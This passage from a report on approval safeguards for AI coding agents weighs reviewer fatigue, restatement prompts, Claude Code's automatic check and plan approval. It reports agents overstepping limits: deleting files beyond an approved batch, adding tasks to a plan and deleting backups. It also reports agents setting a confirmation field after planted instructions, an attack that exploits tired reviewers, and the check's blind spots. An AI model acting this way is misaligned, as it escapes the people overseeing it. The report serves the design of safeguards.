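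| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Share of actions reviewed for the best result | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, reviewing every action was always worse than reviewing somewhat fewer. Turan acknowledges that this follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, and that no people took part. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so the best share to review in ordinary work could be very different from the simulation's 64%.

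An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. Turan simulated a malicious action that came after a run of harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, no attack succeeded until there had been about 100 harmless actions.

Some evidence supports reviewing fewer cases more closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which targeted review detected about 15% more than blanket review at the same false-alarm rate. Microsoft has argued for having people review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

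Fewer prompts may not be enough, however. In one group of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. Although these people should have refused most of their prompts, they blocked 53.9% of the seven, while people who saw all 18 prompts blocked 59.6%. The experiment was too short to tire anyone much, so it doesn't contradict Turan's model, but it suggests that people approve some unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue. For example, 84% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

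When one person runs several agents at once, time spent restating one agent's action also delays the others. Wang and colleagues modelled agents that need missing information from one shared person. They found that the best order for answering questions can't be found by scoring each agent separately, and that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier. The same might apply to approvals, so an agent that will probably need to delete a database could request approval while it still has other work to do.

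### Choosing what to ask about

Under the rule, restatement is easier to justify for actions that are hard to reverse, because mistakes in them cause the largest losses. The action should also have one critical detail that the approver knows independently, or the catch rate may barely rise. Deleting a database meets both conditions if the user already knows which one should be deleted. Running a downloaded script meets only the first, since the user can tell little from its name about what it will do.

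Software also has to recognise such actions reliably, and tool labels are a poor guide. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 25 popular open-source applications with destructive tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. If the applications asked for approval for every tool not labelled safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that looked risky but were not destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

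People might tolerate that many prompts if each took only a click, but typing a restatement for each would waste their effort. A team could instead start by requiring restatements for a short list of actions it chooses, such as deletions in production and payments to new recipients.

A confirmation field that the agent can fill in doesn't count as approval. Yao and colleagues tested a tool that deleted an item only if the request contained `confirm=true`. When planted text told agents to delete a second item but didn't mention the field, the agents still set it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts.

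### Automatic checks as the default

Claude Code began making automatic checking the default in August 2026, starting with individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new interactive sessions on every plan now start with automatic checking, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, where they still start with manual prompts.

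The break-even rule strongly favours using the check over having no safeguard. The check takes no approver time on ordinary actions, and Anthropic reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of legitimate ones. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way. If each false alarm costs $1 in lost time (an invented figure) and the check catches 89% of wrong actions, it is worth using when the loss from a wrong action exceeds about $4.50, leaving out computing costs.

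Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

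*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of the check. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files, in which the user's goal is clear but the exact target, its extent or the level of risk is not. The check missed 81% of the risky actions, and the researchers estimated the true rate at between about 74% and 87%.

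Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check missed 115 of 142 risky actions. Together with Ji and colleagues' rates, this count implies that 51 of the 142 never reached the model that reviews actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. The model reviewed the other 91 and allowed 64 of them. It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed.

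Ji and colleagues don't regard the 81% as contradicting Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real actions, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. They also tested the April version, before Anthropic's later improvements. But ambiguous requests are common in ordinary work, and the check did worst on actions that affected a single object, missing 94.4% of the risky ones. A restatement might help here, because a user who says "cancel my job" usually knows which job they mean, whereas a user who asks the agent to clean up old branches may not know which ones it will choose. Nobody appears to have tested human approvers on these tasks.

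### Restating only what the check blocks

Once an automatic check is running, requiring people to restate every action it allows is hard to justify. If the check stops 89% of wrong actions, only about 0.11 in 1,000 of the remaining actions are wrong, and the threshold in the worked example rises from $1,840 to about $16,700. The threshold may be even higher, because people could be worse at spotting the remaining errors, as Anthropic's testers were with the commands that the check allowed.

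A restatement is much easier to justify when someone wants to override a block. Anthropic reported that the earlier version of the check blocked 83% of wrong actions and 0.4% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if 100 out of 100,000 actions were wrong, the check would block 83 wrong actions and about 400 legitimate ones. About 17% of blocked actions would be wrong, compared with 0.1% of all actions. With the other assumptions unchanged, replacing a one-click override with a restatement would be worthwhile if the loss from a wrong action would exceed about $11.

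Claude Code already does something similar. According to its documentation, a user who wants to clear a block in conversation has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough to allow a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user also has to name the branch. The approval normally covers one action. But the user can instead approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary prompts.

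Naming the branch suits the errors the check tends to make. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions the check had missed, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't mention force-pushing. The user can say whether they meant to include force-pushing.

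But a restatement that appears only after an automatic check blocks an action can't help with errors the check misses. Claude Code therefore also lets users write rules that force a prompt for chosen commands, even when automatic checking is on. Users can still approve these prompts with one click, so a team that wants a restatement would have to add it.

### Plans and rules approved in advance

When someone approves a whole plan, one decision covers many actions, so a minute spent on a plan with 30 actions works out to two seconds per action. They can also object to a bad approach before the agent starts, which restating a single command rarely allows.

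The weakness is that the agent may not do what the plan says. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, a 2026 audit of coding-agent projects, describes agents doing more than developers had approved. In one project, the developers approved deleting one batch of files, and the agent later deleted similar files in two more rounds without asking. In another, the agent took a request to redo some changes as consent to add four tasks to an approved plan, and started them within two minutes.

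Checks during a task can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. When the software chose points along the way for people to confirm, tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end. They saved time because they had less work to redo. That reasoning doesn't apply to an irreversible deletion, which needs a check immediately beforehand even if the step would take little work to repeat.

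Rules written in advance should save even more time, because the user decides once for a whole class of actions. Yan tested this with 35 people, who each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the people who approved each action.

People with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing the rules was included. Yan recruited some of the people with rules later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

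The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at a prompt. All the private-data actions in the simulated day went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. A restatement could strengthen the prompts that "ask" rules produce, though it wouldn't help someone who understands the action and finds it acceptable.

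Software can also work out the permissions for each task, but this causes false refusals too. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that did this. In 11% of tasks, one model removed at least one permission the agent needed. The other did so in 21%.

### Undo and a second person

Undo reduces the loss from a mistake rather than helping people catch more mistakes. Suppose an agent overwrites the wrong file, and restoring the old version takes ten minutes, or $15 of someone's time. With the other assumptions in the worked example, a restatement would be worth its cost only if more than 12% of the agent's file overwrites were wrong. Undo also works on mistakes that people would repeat in their restatements.

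Anthropic lets Claude edit files within a project without a check because programmers can usually reverse those edits. But AmPermBench showed that a changed project file can have effects elsewhere, and restoring the file won't necessarily reverse them. Backups must also be out of the agent's reach. At PocketOS, the agent deleted them along with the database.

Someone also has to notice the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Software could briefly delay actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, so that the user can cancel them. Yan suggests a countdown like this for reversible actions.

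Involving a second person costs more but may catch errors in the plan itself. If a colleague spends a minute on each action and raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points (both invented figures), the loss from a bad action has to exceed $3,000 to justify the colleague's time. Interrupting the colleague's work would raise that threshold. Software teams already spend this time on important code changes. By default, Claude Code's automatic check blocks Claude from merging changes that no person has approved.

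### Matching safeguards to actions

The following matches are judgements from the evidence on each safeguard, since no experiment has compared them all on the same actions.

| Proposed action | What the approver is likely to know | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file that the team can restore | What the change should achieve | Automatic check and undo |
| Delete a database that the user named in the request | Its name, which is already in the request | Software compares the two names, with no typing |
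| Delete a database after a vague request | Perhaps which one they meant | Re-entry if they had one in mind; otherwise a screen showing who uses it |
| Pay a supplier | The payee and the amount | Re-entry, with a warning about recent payments |
| Run a downloaded script | Very little | Automatic check and an isolated environment |
| Send a file to an outside auditor | The recipient, but perhaps not the file's contents | A record of where the contents came from |

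The same kind of action may need a restatement only some of the time. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong when it pays a regular supplier, but one in 200 when the account is new. Under the worked example's other assumptions, re-entry would be worthwhile for payments above about $1,840 to regular suppliers and above about $370 to new accounts. A finance team could set two limits on that basis and let smaller payments go through with a click or an automatic check.
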